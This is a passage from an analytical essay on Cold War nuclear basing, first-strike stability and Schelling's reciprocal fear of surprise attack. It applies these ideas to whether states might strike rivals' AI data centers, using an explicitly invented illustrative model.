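The heaviest attack is somewhat biased against the forward bases, because the researchers assumed two Soviet strikes on them for every American strike. But the forward bases also do badly in the middle column. Moving them farther back saved some bombers but cost more overall, since bombers beyond the American radar network still had little warning.

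Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended the last system in the table, in which bombers refuelled on the ground overseas. Fewer bombers would be lost on the ground if they refuelled in the air, but the tankers cost too much. With a fixed budget of $40 billion and a medium-sized Soviet attack, a force that refuelled on the ground overseas could destroy 501 targets, compared with 165 for one that fought from forward bases and 88 for one that relied on tankers.

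### Being somewhere else

The recommended system protected bombers mainly by keeping them away from the base when the bombs arrived. A bomber would stay at a refuelling base near the Soviet Union for two or three hours. Air Force intelligence thought Soviet forces would need at least four and a half hours to notice and attack bombers landing in Britain, and more than ten hours for those landing in Morocco. SAC would have more of these bases than it needed, use them irregularly and send out decoy flights, so an attacker would probably waste bombs on an empty runway and buried fuel tanks.

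In the United States, the researchers wanted more radar, fewer bases near the coasts, and enough crew on hand to get aircraft out quickly from bases that would have little warning. They also wanted SAC to separate its plan for escaping from its plan for attacking. Bombers would take off automatically, without committing anyone to war, whenever radar showed a certain number of unidentified aircraft, perhaps two or three times a year.

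The Soviet Union could counter more obvious protections by building more or bigger bombs. Spreading SAC's bombers out to one squadron per American base would have meant adding 102 bases to the 30 already planned, and about 150 Soviet bombs might have cancelled the benefit. A bigger bomb could defeat wider spacing between parked aircraft. Leaving before the attack was much harder to counter, but a data center cannot leave, so its owner would have to rely on the kinds of protection that Wohlstetter trusted least.

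### Why a bigger force did not help

Even evacuation needed warning, and ballistic missiles would give very little. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) concluded that the protections planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles that arrived essentially without warning. Wohlstetter and Hoffman thought the Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade.

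By 1956 the Soviet Union had also tested much larger bombs and begun producing better long-range bombers. RAND now said well-planned surprise attacks could prevent the United States from retaliating on a large scale. SAC still presented an attacker with few targets, and they were soft. Its warning system had large gaps, its crews reacted slowly, and the bombers that did escape might have nowhere to refuel and rearm. RAND proposed about fifty remedies, including radar coverage to the south, emergency airfields, better communications and blast shelters for aircraft. Together they would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defence.

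It recommended spending that 5 percent whether the country bought more bombers or fewer. Deterrence depends on the force that would survive an attack, which might be very small however large the original force was. Many people assumed instead that a bigger or more modern force deterred better, and the usual American response to a new Soviet bomber was to build more American ones. But if the bombers stand unprotected on the same bases, doubling their number lets the enemy destroy twice as many with the same bombs.

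A large unprotected force may also make an attack more likely, because an enemy who fears it has the same reason to shoot first as Schelling's gunmen. RAND wrote that such an enemy "could win if and only if he struck first." A weaker force would frighten him less, and he could not expect to win by striking first against a well-protected one.

RAND also criticised official war games for hiding the problem. The organisers had usually assumed that SAC would get warning, instead of letting the Soviet players try to attack without it. In most games, the Soviet attack devastated the United States and SAC devastated the Soviet Union in return. Some games had Soviet bombers fly straight at the strongest American defences to give the defenders practice.

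### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for RAND in 1958 and published in shorter form in *Foreign Affairs* the following January. Schelling cited this essay to readers who thought American bombers were safe. Wohlstetter argued that having hydrogen bombs was different from being able to deliver them after a surprise attack, and he listed six hurdles a retaliating force has to clear. The essay's title mocked the common belief that neither side could attack once both had hydrogen bombs.

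A retaliatory force must first operate through years of peace at a bearable cost and without disastrous accidents or false alarms. Keeping every bomber in the air would protect them from a surprise attack, but it would soon exhaust the crews and the budget. Then the force must survive the attack. Next, someone with authority must decide to retaliate and get the order to the survivors, possibly after the capital and the main communications centers have been destroyed. The bombers need enough fuel to reach their targets, which may be impossible if the tankers have been destroyed. They must then get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles that are fully alert and face only what remains of the force. Finally, they must do serious damage even though the enemy chose the date of the attack and may have evacuated its cities beforehand.

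A force can do well at most of these hurdles and still fail. If a fifth of 1,000 bombers survived, and half of those left were lost at each of two later hurdles, only 50 would reach their targets. The hurdles also conflict, because bases near the Soviet Union made it easier for bombers to reach their targets but harder for them to survive. When a General Smith objected that Wohlstetter had undervalued such bases, Wohlstetter replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that he considered them indispensable and had discussed only their role in supporting the deterrent force.

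Wohlstetter also questioned how much damage would deter an attack. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. He thought that in a desperate crisis, Soviet leaders might expect to lose fewer than that by attacking first and more by waiting. The threat of retaliation by a few stray bombers might not stop them.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an admiring comment on Wohlstetter's article, accepted that deterrence depended on what would survive a first strike. But it also called for strength that was "overwhelming — not marginal", which an air force could easily read as a reason to buy more bombers, even though RAND had been saying for two years that numbers alone would not solve the problem.

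### What the United States did, and why

Over the next decade the United States protected its nuclear forces in most of the ways Wohlstetter wanted, and in some he had not proposed. SAC began keeping bombers on alert in October 1957, and by 1960 about a third of its bombers could take off within fifteen minutes. It spread aircraft over more bases and kept a few loaded bombers in the air. The first submarine with nuclear-armed ballistic missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Two years later the Air Force started putting its new Minuteman missiles into underground concrete silos, spaced widely enough that one explosion could not destroy two.

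RAND's admirers have often given the basing study more credit for this than the evidence supports. Wohlstetter and colleagues themselves noted that SAC already planned to operate its B-36s from the United States with brief stops overseas, and they described their recommendation as extending that method to the B-47s. They also noted that the Air Force had begun changing its plans for the B-47s by early 1954. RAND had briefed officers throughout the Air Force by then, so the study may well have caused some of that change. But the Air Force's own Air Defense Command had also studied SAC's vulnerability, and growing Soviet stockpiles would have been hard to ignore even without the study.

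From 1957 SAC bought hundreds of KC-135 jet tankers and relied on refuelling in the air, which the RAND researchers had rejected as too expensive. The missile submarines came mainly from the Navy, which had its own reasons for wanting a nuclear role. RAND's influence is clearer in the idea of sheltering weapons from missiles, which its researchers studied years before the Air Force had silos, and in the procedure later called "fail-safe". Under fail-safe, bombers take off when warning is serious but uncertain, fly to a set point, and turn back unless they receive a definite order to continue. RAND's broader achievement was to persuade officials to judge a nuclear force by how much of it would survive an attack.

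Silos protected missiles well at first because early missiles were inaccurate. A concrete silo can withstand a near miss that would flatten a parked bomber, so an attacker needs a close hit on every silo. RAND had recommended shelters because they exploited this inaccuracy. The protection lasted for years, but only until missiles became more accurate. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) already asked, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, whether large numbers of hardened missiles would be enough to make deterrence stable. By the late 1970s, accurate missiles with several warheads each had revived the fear that one side could destroy most of the other's silos in a single attack. Submarines at sea did not have this problem because they had no fixed location.

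### What exposure does to the owner

An enemy who sees an opportunity is one danger, but a government that knows its own weapons are exposed also has reason to use them early. It can launch when its radars indicate an attack, at the risk that the warning is false, or it can strike before any attack comes.

General Curtis LeMay is supposed to have preferred striking first. In 1957 Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, helped lead a committee that President Eisenhower had appointed to study how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. That September he looked into SAC's readiness. As Sprague later told the story, he watched a practice alert in which the bombers failed to take off within the warning time they could expect, and he raised this with LeMay. LeMay was not worried. He said that American reconnaissance aircraft were watching the Soviet Union, and that if he saw the Russians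 massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered that it was his policy.

This famous story relies on Sprague's memory. The journalist Fred Kaplan published it in *The Wizards of Armageddon* in 1983, drawing on interviews with Sprague more than twenty years after the event. Some details should be treated with caution. LeMay had commanded SAC for almost nine years, but he had left that summer to become the Air Force's vice chief of staff, so he no longer commanded the bombers. American aircraft often flew along Soviet borders, but they crossed Soviet territory far too rarely to keep a constant watch on its airfields.

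An earlier document makes the substance of the story more believable. In March 1954 a Navy captain, William Moore, took notes at a SAC briefing, and the historian David Alan Rosenberg published them in 1981. Someone asked LeMay how his plans fitted with the policy that the United States would never strike first. According to Moore, LeMay said that he did not advocate preventive war, but he believed the country would not hesitate to strike first if an enemy pushed it far enough into a corner. This prediction about the government is milder than what Sprague remembered, but it shows that LeMay was thinking about pre-emption and was willing to say so to other officers.

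SAC's missions encouraged such thinking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave high priority to destroying Soviet bombers on their bases, and Wohlstetter and colleagues observed that an earlier attack would serve this purpose better, since bombers that had already left could not be destroyed there. But they doubted that the mission would succeed, because the Soviet Union could use the same protections they were recommending to SAC and was better at keeping the locations of its bases secret.

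Two years later RAND rejected pre-emption as a substitute for protecting SAC, because an American president would need time and wide consultation to make such a decision, and the secret might get out. The bombers would still need protection during that time, since the enemy might strike before the Americans decided. LeMay's reported remark avoids the delay of a presidential decision by leaving out the president, but it does not remove the need to protect the bombers. If Soviet leaders had learned that a senior American general meant to attack at the first sign of preparation, they would have had reason to hide their preparations or to move first.

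Launching on warning risks responding to a false alarm. On 9 November 1979 American warning computers showed a huge Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system by mistake. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing, and stood the forces down within minutes. Commanders can recall bombers after an error like this, as Wohlstetter's fail-safe procedure allowed, but they cannot recall missiles. A president can wait to see whether a warning is real if he believes that most of the country's missiles will survive an attack, but he may feel unable to wait if he thinks they will be gone in twenty minutes.

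Some American missiles seemed likely to make both sides nervous. Between 1958 and 1962 the United States sent Thor missiles to Britain and Jupiter missiles to Italy and Turkey. They stood above ground, took time to fuel, and were close enough for Soviet forces to destroy quickly. Since few would have survived an attack, they were mainly useful to a side that fired first, whatever the Americans intended. In 1962 Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the missiles in Turkey to help settle the Cuban missile crisis.

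### Was the balance really so delicate?

P.M.S. Blackett, a British physicist, thought Wohlstetter had greatly exaggerated the danger. Blackett had won a Nobel Prize and had pioneered operational research, the mathematical study of military operations, during the Second World War. In *Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking*, published in the magazine *Encounter* in 1961, he argued that the balance was much steadier than Wohlstetter claimed, since no sane government would stake its existence on destroying nearly all of an enemy's weapons in one attack. He also thought American analysts had treated what the Soviet Union could do as what it meant to do. He later pointed out that the Soviet Union had built far fewer intercontinental weapons than it could have, which looked more like an effort to deter an attack than to launch one.

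Blackett was largely right about the number of Soviet missiles and bombers. In 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the real number was even lower. The Soviet long-range bomber force, which American officials had expected to reach several hundred, stayed below 200. The RAND researchers were more accurate about bombs. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen later estimated that the Soviet Union had about 400 nuclear weapons in 1956, close to the figure in the basing study.

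The basing study also contains evidence for the charge about intent. Wohlstetter and his colleagues expected the Soviet Union to make SAC a top-priority target because destroying it would be so useful. They wrote that the Russians would have as much incentive to strike first in 1956 as the Japanese had in 1941. But they admitted that Soviet leaders might be unable or unwilling to do what the attack required, such as coordinating hundreds of aircraft across the Arctic and sending many of the crews on one-way missions. They also noted that the Soviet air force seemed to have little ability to refuel in the air. Later historians, including Kaplan, have made similar criticisms. An attack can look easy on paper if the analyst assumes that everything goes well for the attacker.

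If the Soviet Union had destroyed 85 percent of SAC's medium bombers, about 240 would have remained, though some of those were reconnaissance aircraft and the others would still have faced the later hurdles. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder. If he was right, a few surviving bombers were enough to deter an attack, and the balance was never very delicate. Wohlstetter's point about the 20 million war dead assumes that Soviet leaders would have weighed such losses more coolly. Stalin might have, but that is harder to imagine of his successors, who had lived through that war and spent much of their time trying to avoid another.

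Wohlstetter's best reply holds even if Soviet leaders were not reckless. Planners in 1954 did not know what those leaders wanted and lacked the archival evidence available forty years later. Intentions could also change much faster than an air force could build new bases. RAND pointed to a meeting of American Army staff on 26 November 1941 that judged a Japanese attack improbable because it would be too hazardous for Japan. Japan attacked eleven days later, even though the Japanese had been debating whether the odds at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 for or against them, and most thought they were against.

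Wohlstetter and colleagues argued that if they overestimated Soviet capabilities in 1956, "the enemy will have corrected our error by 1961". This was wrong about long-range bombers and missiles in 1961, but right by the end of the decade, when the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. Protecting SAC was also cheap, and a government could justify it without expecting an attack, just as a homeowner might spend 5 percent of a house's value on fire protection without expecting a fire. Shelters and alert crews also did not threaten the Soviet Union in the way that more bombers would have.

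Blackett's criticism applies most strongly to the conclusions that others drew. Fear of a surprise attack helped to spread belief in a nonexistent "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and that belief helped to justify building about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Protecting a force because an enemy might attack it is different from planning on the assumption that the enemy will. The same distinction applied in Moscow. Soviet planners who judged the United States by its capabilities would have seen a large bomber force, parked in the open, that could do the most damage by attacking first. They could not count on American restraint either, and at least one American general would have given them little reason to, if Sprague remembered correctly.

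## When striking first pays

An enemy can gain by striking exposed bombers first, which gives their owner a reason to use them early. When both sides have such forces, each must also wonder how nervous the other is. Schelling asked whether these worries could build on each other until two governments that preferred peace went to war.

Schelling's example was a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects *him* to shoot, and either belief is a reason to fire. He called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

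### Reciprocal fear

Schelling tested the idea with a small game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, being the victim of one is worth −0.5, and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A government that trusts its rival will not attack, since peace is worth more than a successful attack. But that can change if everyone knows there is some chance that the rival will attack anyway, through an accident or because its leaders are irrational. If that chance is 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.7 on average and attacking 0.4. If it is 60 percent, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. Attacking becomes the better choice when the chance exceeds 50 percent.

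In Schelling's game, mutual fear does not increase a 20 percent risk of attack. Both governments can see that 20 percent is too low to make either of them attack in self-defence, so the risk each faces stays at 20 percent. But once the risk from one government passes 50 percent, its rival will attack in self-defence. The riskier government expects this and attacks too, so war is certain however peaceful the rival was to begin with.

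A government may gain by giving up some of its power to surprise an enemy. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can't do business until both have one.

The spiral of fear does appear when governments depend on imperfect warning. A radar crew can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. If a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it will want to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Each adjustment is sensible, but together they leave both sides in more danger. Schelling found that two evenly matched sides might do better with no warning systems at all. An agreement to require stronger evidence before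 launching would be hard to enforce, because nobody can inspect how a government will read the evidence in a future emergency.

Data centers would make it harder to judge whether an attack has begun. Radar crews usually learn within hours whether a blip was a bomber. A run of failed chips or a power cut at an AI campus could be sabotage or an ordinary fault, and the owner might not know which for weeks.

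In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling traced much of the danger to geography and technology, in passages reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026). In 1914 the armies of continental Europe travelled by rail, and each wanted to reach the border first. The steps that prepared a country for war also launched it, and pausing halfway risked disrupting the whole timetable. If the same countries had been islands separated by a hundred miles of rough water, the same technology would have favoured the side that waited to be invaded.

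To judge the danger of war, Schelling wanted to know how much a side would gain by "jumping the gun" and how safe it was to wait. Like the RAND researchers, he thought that comparing the size of the two forces revealed little about that danger.

### Why more missiles can be steadier

Schelling showed with simple arithmetic that a first strike can become more likely as the number of missiles falls. Suppose a government can punish an attacker only if 100 of its missiles survive the attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

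| Missiles each side has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | one-half | just over 200 |
| 400 | three-quarters | just over 800 |
| 800 | seven-eighths | just over 2,400 |

Every time the defender doubles its force, the attacker has to aim one more missile at each target. If both sides have 200 missiles, either can almost disarm the other with its existing force. If both have 800, an attacker would need three times its force to do the same. At that size, neither side needs to panic if it falls a little behind, and a government that planned to cheat on an arms agreement would have to secretly build 1,600 more missiles.

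Schelling called this a greatly simplified view and didn't regard it as a strong argument for arms races. He assumed that the attacker fired everything at once, without checking which targets it had already hit, and that one missile could destroy at most one other. The second assumption stopped being true in the 1970s, when both superpowers put several separately aimed warheads on a single missile.

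In 1983, for example, a commission appointed by President Reagan recommended putting 100 new M-X missiles, with ten warheads each, in existing silos. At Schelling's even odds, an attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would use 200 warheads and destroy 750 on average. If each silo had held a single warhead, the same attack would have destroyed only 75. In 2010 the Obama administration wanted to reduce the number of warheads on American land-based missiles for this reason. Its review of nuclear policy gave the aim as "reducing the incentives for either side to strike first" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

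Like the M-X, the biggest AI data centers put a great deal of value in one target. If a country spread its chips over more sites, an attacker would need more weapons. But the larger missile forces Schelling described were more stable because the surviving missiles could retaliate. A surviving data center can keep training models, but it can't retaliate unless its owner has connected it to something that can.

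### An index of first-strike stability

American officials were trying to quantify this problem by October 1958, when a top-secret paper, *Stability*, used a mathematical model of surprise attack and retaliation to judge proposals for arms inspection. Thirty years later, Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, developed a simpler measure with David Thaler, which Kent explained in his 2008 memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*.

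Kent had been uneasy about the usual test of deterrence, which compared what the Soviet Union would lose by starting a nuclear war with what it would lose by keeping the peace. Because the test assumed that peace involved no losses, it nearly always showed that deterrence would hold. But in a deep crisis, a government may doubt that peace is still possible. It would then compare its losses from striking first with its expected losses from waiting, which are the losses from being struck first multiplied by the chance of that happening.

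In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) described first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. Kent treated this as only one part of crisis stability. Stress, bad information and misread intentions could also start a war, but he didn't think anyone could measure them, so he analyzed only the weapons.

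The index itself appeared the following year in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*. It begins with the cost of a nuclear war to one side:

Cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

Damage is the fraction of what a country values, such as its people and industry, that the war destroys. The second term reflects the assumption that a government at war also wants to hurt its enemy, though much less than it wants to avoid being hurt. Kent chose the weight of 0.3, which other users could change. If each side destroyed 70 percent of what the other valued, the cost to each would be 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

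Kent and Thaler worked out this cost for each country twice, once for striking first and once for being struck first. They divided the first-strike cost by the second-strike cost, then multiplied the two countries' results:

Index = (US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second)

The index is 1 if neither side would reduce its cost by striking first, and 0 if either side could avoid all cost by doing so. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, uses the same product of two ratios.

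In an invented example with two equal countries, whichever strikes first suffers 60 percent damage and inflicts 80 percent. The cost of striking first is then 0.66 and the cost of striking second is 0.92, which gives a ratio of 0.72 for each country and an index of 0.51. If both countries move most of their missiles onto hidden submarines, striking first might reduce the attacker's own damage only from 80 percent to 78 percent. The ratio then rises to 0.97 and the index to 0.94.

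If peace brings no losses, a government expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting once it believes the chance of being attacked exceeds its ratio. In the example, a government with exposed missiles would strike if it thought an attack more than 72 percent likely, while one with hidden submarines would have to be at least 97 percent sure.

Kent and his colleagues judged the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s to be fairly stable. Some of their other findings were less welcome to supporters of arms control. Sending more submarines to sea during a crisis raised the index, even though it looks warlike, because submarines at sea are hard to destroy. Cutting the number of submarines by treaty could lower the index unless each country also kept a larger share of them at sea. Kent recalled that his team decided not to emphasise one finding, that a country that broke a treaty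 by hiding extra missiles might make war less likely. A rival that knew about the missiles but couldn't find them would have no hope of destroying them.

Missile defences could also reduce stability. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences against the other superpower's missiles would generally do so. In one of Kent's hypothetical cases, each side can shoot down 3,800 warheads. If the United States strikes first, the Soviet Union can still reply with 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 get through. If the Soviet Union strikes first, it destroys enough American missiles to limit the reply to 3,800 warheads, and its defences stop them all. Soviet cities are therefore safe from missiles only if the Soviet Union strikes first, which Kent called "conditional survival".

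Kent's method treats nuclear war as always worse than peace. Canavan dropped that assumption by supposing that a hostile government also counts leaving its enemy unharmed as a loss. In one of his cases, the loss is 0.38 from doing nothing, 0.33 from striking first and 0.74 from being struck first. A government sure of striking first would prefer war to peace. But a government with only an even chance of going first would expect a loss of about 0.54, so it would avoid the confrontation. It would have to be about 88 percent sure of going first before it preferred war. Rivals in a race to superintelligence are closer to Canavan's governments than to Kent's, because each might be glad to see the other's data centers destroyed.

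### A model of exposed assets

The model below is an original illustration and comes from none of the works cited here. Its numbers are invented to show how the incentives work, and they are not estimates. Two states each own something valuable that the other can destroy, and one of them is deciding whether to strike. Its decision depends on five quantities:

- *L* is the value of its own exposed asset.
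- *G* is its gain from destroying the rival's asset.
- *r* is the chance that whichever side is struck first still destroys the striker's asset.
- *K* is the cost of the wider conflict that follows any attack.
- *q* is the chance, as the state sees it, that the rival will strike if it waits.

A state that strikes gains *G*, loses its own asset, worth *L*, with probability *r*, and suffers a further loss *K*, so its expected payoff is *G* − *rL* − *K*. If it waits, nothing happens unless the rival strikes, which has probability *q*. The state then loses its asset, suffers the loss *K*, and destroys the rival's asset in return with probability *r*. The expected payoff from waiting is therefore *q*(*rG* − *L* − *K*).

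If the state is certain that an attack is coming, *q* is 1, and striking is worth (1 − *r*)(*G* + *L*) more than waiting. The harm from wider conflict doesn't affect this difference, because there will be a conflict whatever the state does. As long as the assets are worth anything, striking first is better unless *r* is 1, meaning that retaliation is certain to succeed.

The next table works through five cases with *K* set at 30.

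| Case | *L* | *G* | *r* | Value of striking | Value of waiting if attack is certain | The state strikes if *q* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 100 | 0 | 0.95 | −125 | −130 | above 0.96 |
| Vulnerable forces | 100 | 80 | 0.2 | 30 | −114 | anything, even 0 |
| Equal compute, likely retaliation | 100 | 80 | 0.9 | −40 | −58 | above 0.69 |
| Equal compute, uncertain retaliation | 100 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 | −90 | above 0 |
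| Little compute of its own | 20 | 80 | 0.9 | 32 | 22 | anything, even 0 |

The cities fit Schelling's description of hostages. A government that destroys its rival's cities gains nothing and will almost certainly lose its own, so it would have to be nearly sure the rival would attack before striking first made sense. The vulnerable forces resemble the American bombers that RAND studied in the 1950s. Destroying them is useful and also removes most of the rival's power to retaliate, so striking first makes sense even against a rival that would never have attacked.

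Two states with equal compute and a 90 percent chance of retaliation fall in between. They can remain at peace indefinitely if each thinks the other is less than 69 percent likely to attack. That leaves a wide margin for ordinary suspicion, though a much narrower one than if the hostages were cities. At a 50 percent chance of retaliation, the margin disappears. The expected gains from an unprovoked strike then equal the expected losses, so even the slightest fear of attack makes striking first the better choice.

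### Retaliation from somewhere else

Bombers and data centers differ mainly in *r*. A surprise attack on parked bombers destroyed the means of retaliation. A state that lost all its AI chips would still have nuclear missiles in submarines and silos, and it could use conventional missiles or hackers to wreck the attacker's chips in return. So *r* may well stay high, and leaving compute exposed need not create the kind of fear that might have led someone like Curtis LeMay to attack first.

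*r* depends on whether the victim can retaliate, knows whom to blame and is willing to act. A missile strike on a data center would leave little doubt about the damage or, usually, the attacker, but covert sabotage might leave a great deal. Sabotage would probably also lead to a smaller conflict, which lowers *K*. An unprovoked attack yields 30 if the two states have equal compute, *r* is 0.5 and *K* is 0. The proponents of MAIM prefer sabotage and cyberattacks to missiles partly because they are less likely to start a war, but that also makes them the attacks a government would be most tempted to try.

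Even a state that expects no attack will strike if the gain *G* is greater than *rL* + *K*, which is 120 for equal compute with likely retaliation. It holds back when *G* is 80, but *G* would rise if the rival seemed close to superintelligence. A government that feared losing its independence might value the destruction of the rival's chips at 150 or 500, and it would then strike a rival that it knew to be peaceful. Making retaliation more certain has a limited effect on this preventive motive, because even certain retaliation (*r* = 1) raises the threshold only to 130.

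In passages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling describes a similar danger between superpowers that have given up their nuclear weapons but still know how to build them. Whichever side expected to rearm first would also expect to dominate the other, even if its lead was only days. Nuclear factories would become the main target of any war, "like the king in chess", and an attacker could use ordinary explosives, commandos or saboteurs against them. The factories would be dangerous because of what they might soon produce, as a rival's data centers are in the argument for MAIM. But the United States and China, unlike Schelling's disarmed superpowers, have plenty of nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

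A state with little compute has the strongest preventive motive in the table. It gains 32 from an unprovoked attack because it risks an asset worth only 20 to destroy one worth much more. Even if it were certain to be attacked, it could wait and still come out 22 ahead, since its retaliation would probably destroy far more than it had lost. Its advantage from striking first is therefore greatest when it has no fear of being attacked.

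Its richer rival has more to lose and less to gain. Suppose the rival's own compute is worth 100 and destroying the poorer state's is worth only 16 to it. With the same *r* and *K*, it should wait unless an attack is at least 90 percent likely. But it can also do the poorer state's sums and see that an attack is coming. It then strikes first, accepting a loss of 104 to avoid one of 116. The poorer state's preventive motive gives the richer state a pre-emptive one, just as one dangerous government was enough to make both attack in Schelling's game. Canavan found the roles reversed among nuclear powers. The strong side was tempted to attack because it could do great damage with a small part of its force, and the weak side was tempted to pre-empt before it lost what little it had.

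The results depend heavily on *K*, the loss a state would suffer in a wider conflict. The poorer state stops making unprovoked attacks once *K* exceeds 62. If *K* were 1,000, which might be more realistic for a war between nuclear powers, two states with equal compute and likely retaliation would wait unless they thought an attack was more than 98 percent likely. In that case, fear of nuclear war would provide most of the deterrence, and the exposed data centers would add little. A high *K* also restrains a government only if it still believes it can avoid the conflict.

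Exposed data centers would be much more like bombers if armed forces came to rely on them. Suppose a country's data centers ran the AI systems that found targets, guided its air defences or carried out its cyberattacks. Destroying them would weaken its retaliation, so *r* would fall. For two states with equal compute, a drop in *r* from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for attacking from 69 percent to 27 percent. *G* would probably rise too, because the attack would weaken an army as well as slow a research project. An agreement to keep data centers exposed might therefore start out fairly safe and become dangerous as military reliance on them grew, even if the buildings were never moved or changed.

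### What the model leaves out

The model includes only one decision, but real rivals would go on dealing with each other. An attacked state could rebuild its data centers and retaliate years later, and the memory of that retaliation might restrain other governments. Or the two sides might sabotage each other constantly at a low level, which the model can't represent. Governments may also act more cautiously when they know the situation is unstable. Schelling suggested that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes quarrelsome passengers more careful, and defenders of agreed exposure could make the same argument about data centers.

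In the bargaining game in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019), aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when conflict does little harm and going first is a large advantage. Otherwise, it encourages the other side to back down. The states in the table can't back down because they can only strike or wait to be struck, but a government that feared for its data centers might offer concessions.

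Assets in the model are either intact or destroyed, but a real attack might cut power to one campus for a month and leave a dozen others running. The victim could answer in kind, which might keep the fighting small, though the option of a small attack could also tempt a government that would never order a large one. Partial damage also affects the preventive motive, because delaying a rival by three months would be worth much less than stopping it, unless the attacker was itself three months from finishing.

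No government could fill in the table with any confidence. It would have to guess how much its rival valued its data centers, how willing the rival was to retaliate, and what the rival believed about it. Canavan warned that a state that misjudged its opponent's costs or aims might strike too early or too late. Leaders in a crisis may not calculate this way at all. An exhausted president who has decided that war is inevitable is in effect setting *q* at 1, regardless of the evidence. Paul Davis, another RAND researcher, tried to account for this in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989) by modeling how people make decisions.

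Finally, the model has only two states. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the nuclear version to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form. With data centers, a third state could overtake two rivals that had destroyed each other's chips, so each rival would gain less from attacking than the table shows. The third state might also want them to fight. Schelling credited the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns with the idea that a mischievous outsider could start a war between two powers that distrust each other, through an act that each might blame on the other. An anonymous cyberattack on a data center would work well for this.

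## Whether compute counts as a military force or a civilian asset

In the model of two rival states, which used invented figures for compute, exposed cities and exposed bombers gave opposite results. It would help to know whether data centers are more like cities or bombers. Strategists call cities countervalue targets and bombers counterforce targets, but American planners drew that distinction with cities and air bases in mind, and they never agreed on how to classify most of the targets in between.

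### From atomic targeting to "no cities"

Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) gave priority to an "Air Power Battle" against Soviet bombers, air defenses, atomic stockpiles, control centers and the industry that directly supported air power. After winning that battle, SAC would attack whatever else contributed to Soviet war-making. Aircraft factories were therefore urgent military targets, to be struck before steel mills. The National Security Archive (2015), which published the study, notes that the planners also listed "population" as a target in every city, including Moscow, Beijing and East Berlin.

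The armed services disagreed about targets partly because they had different weapons. *Planning for the Unthinkable* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Air Force intended its early long-range missiles for use against cities, while the Navy had called attacks on urban and industrial centers "immoral" and "unmilitary". By about 1960 their positions had nearly reversed. The Navy's submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city, and the Navy now argued that a modest number would deter the Soviet Union. The Air Force, which had far more weapons, wanted to destroy Soviet forces. In 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, sided with the Air Force.

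The first integrated American war plan covered both military and urban-industrial targets. A briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1961) summarised an earlier study that compared a list of each kind with an "optimum mix" of the two. The study found shortcomings in each separate list but no major ones in the mix. The plan accordingly aimed at airfields, missile storage, control centers and at least 130 cities in the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

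In a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962, McNamara argued that the main targets in a nuclear war should be the enemy's forces, not its civilians (*The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara, 1962). The United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society if it had to, which would give Moscow "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities".

Schelling took seriously the strategy of attacking an enemy's weapons while sparing its cities, but noticed that it combined two ideas. In passages that appear in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), he explains that a government attacks enemy weapons to destroy them before they can be used, and spares enemy cities to keep them as hostages. Neither idea requires the other, and they can conflict. For example, a campaign against Soviet missiles would be noisy and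 confusing, and Soviet leaders might rush to fire at American cities while they still could.

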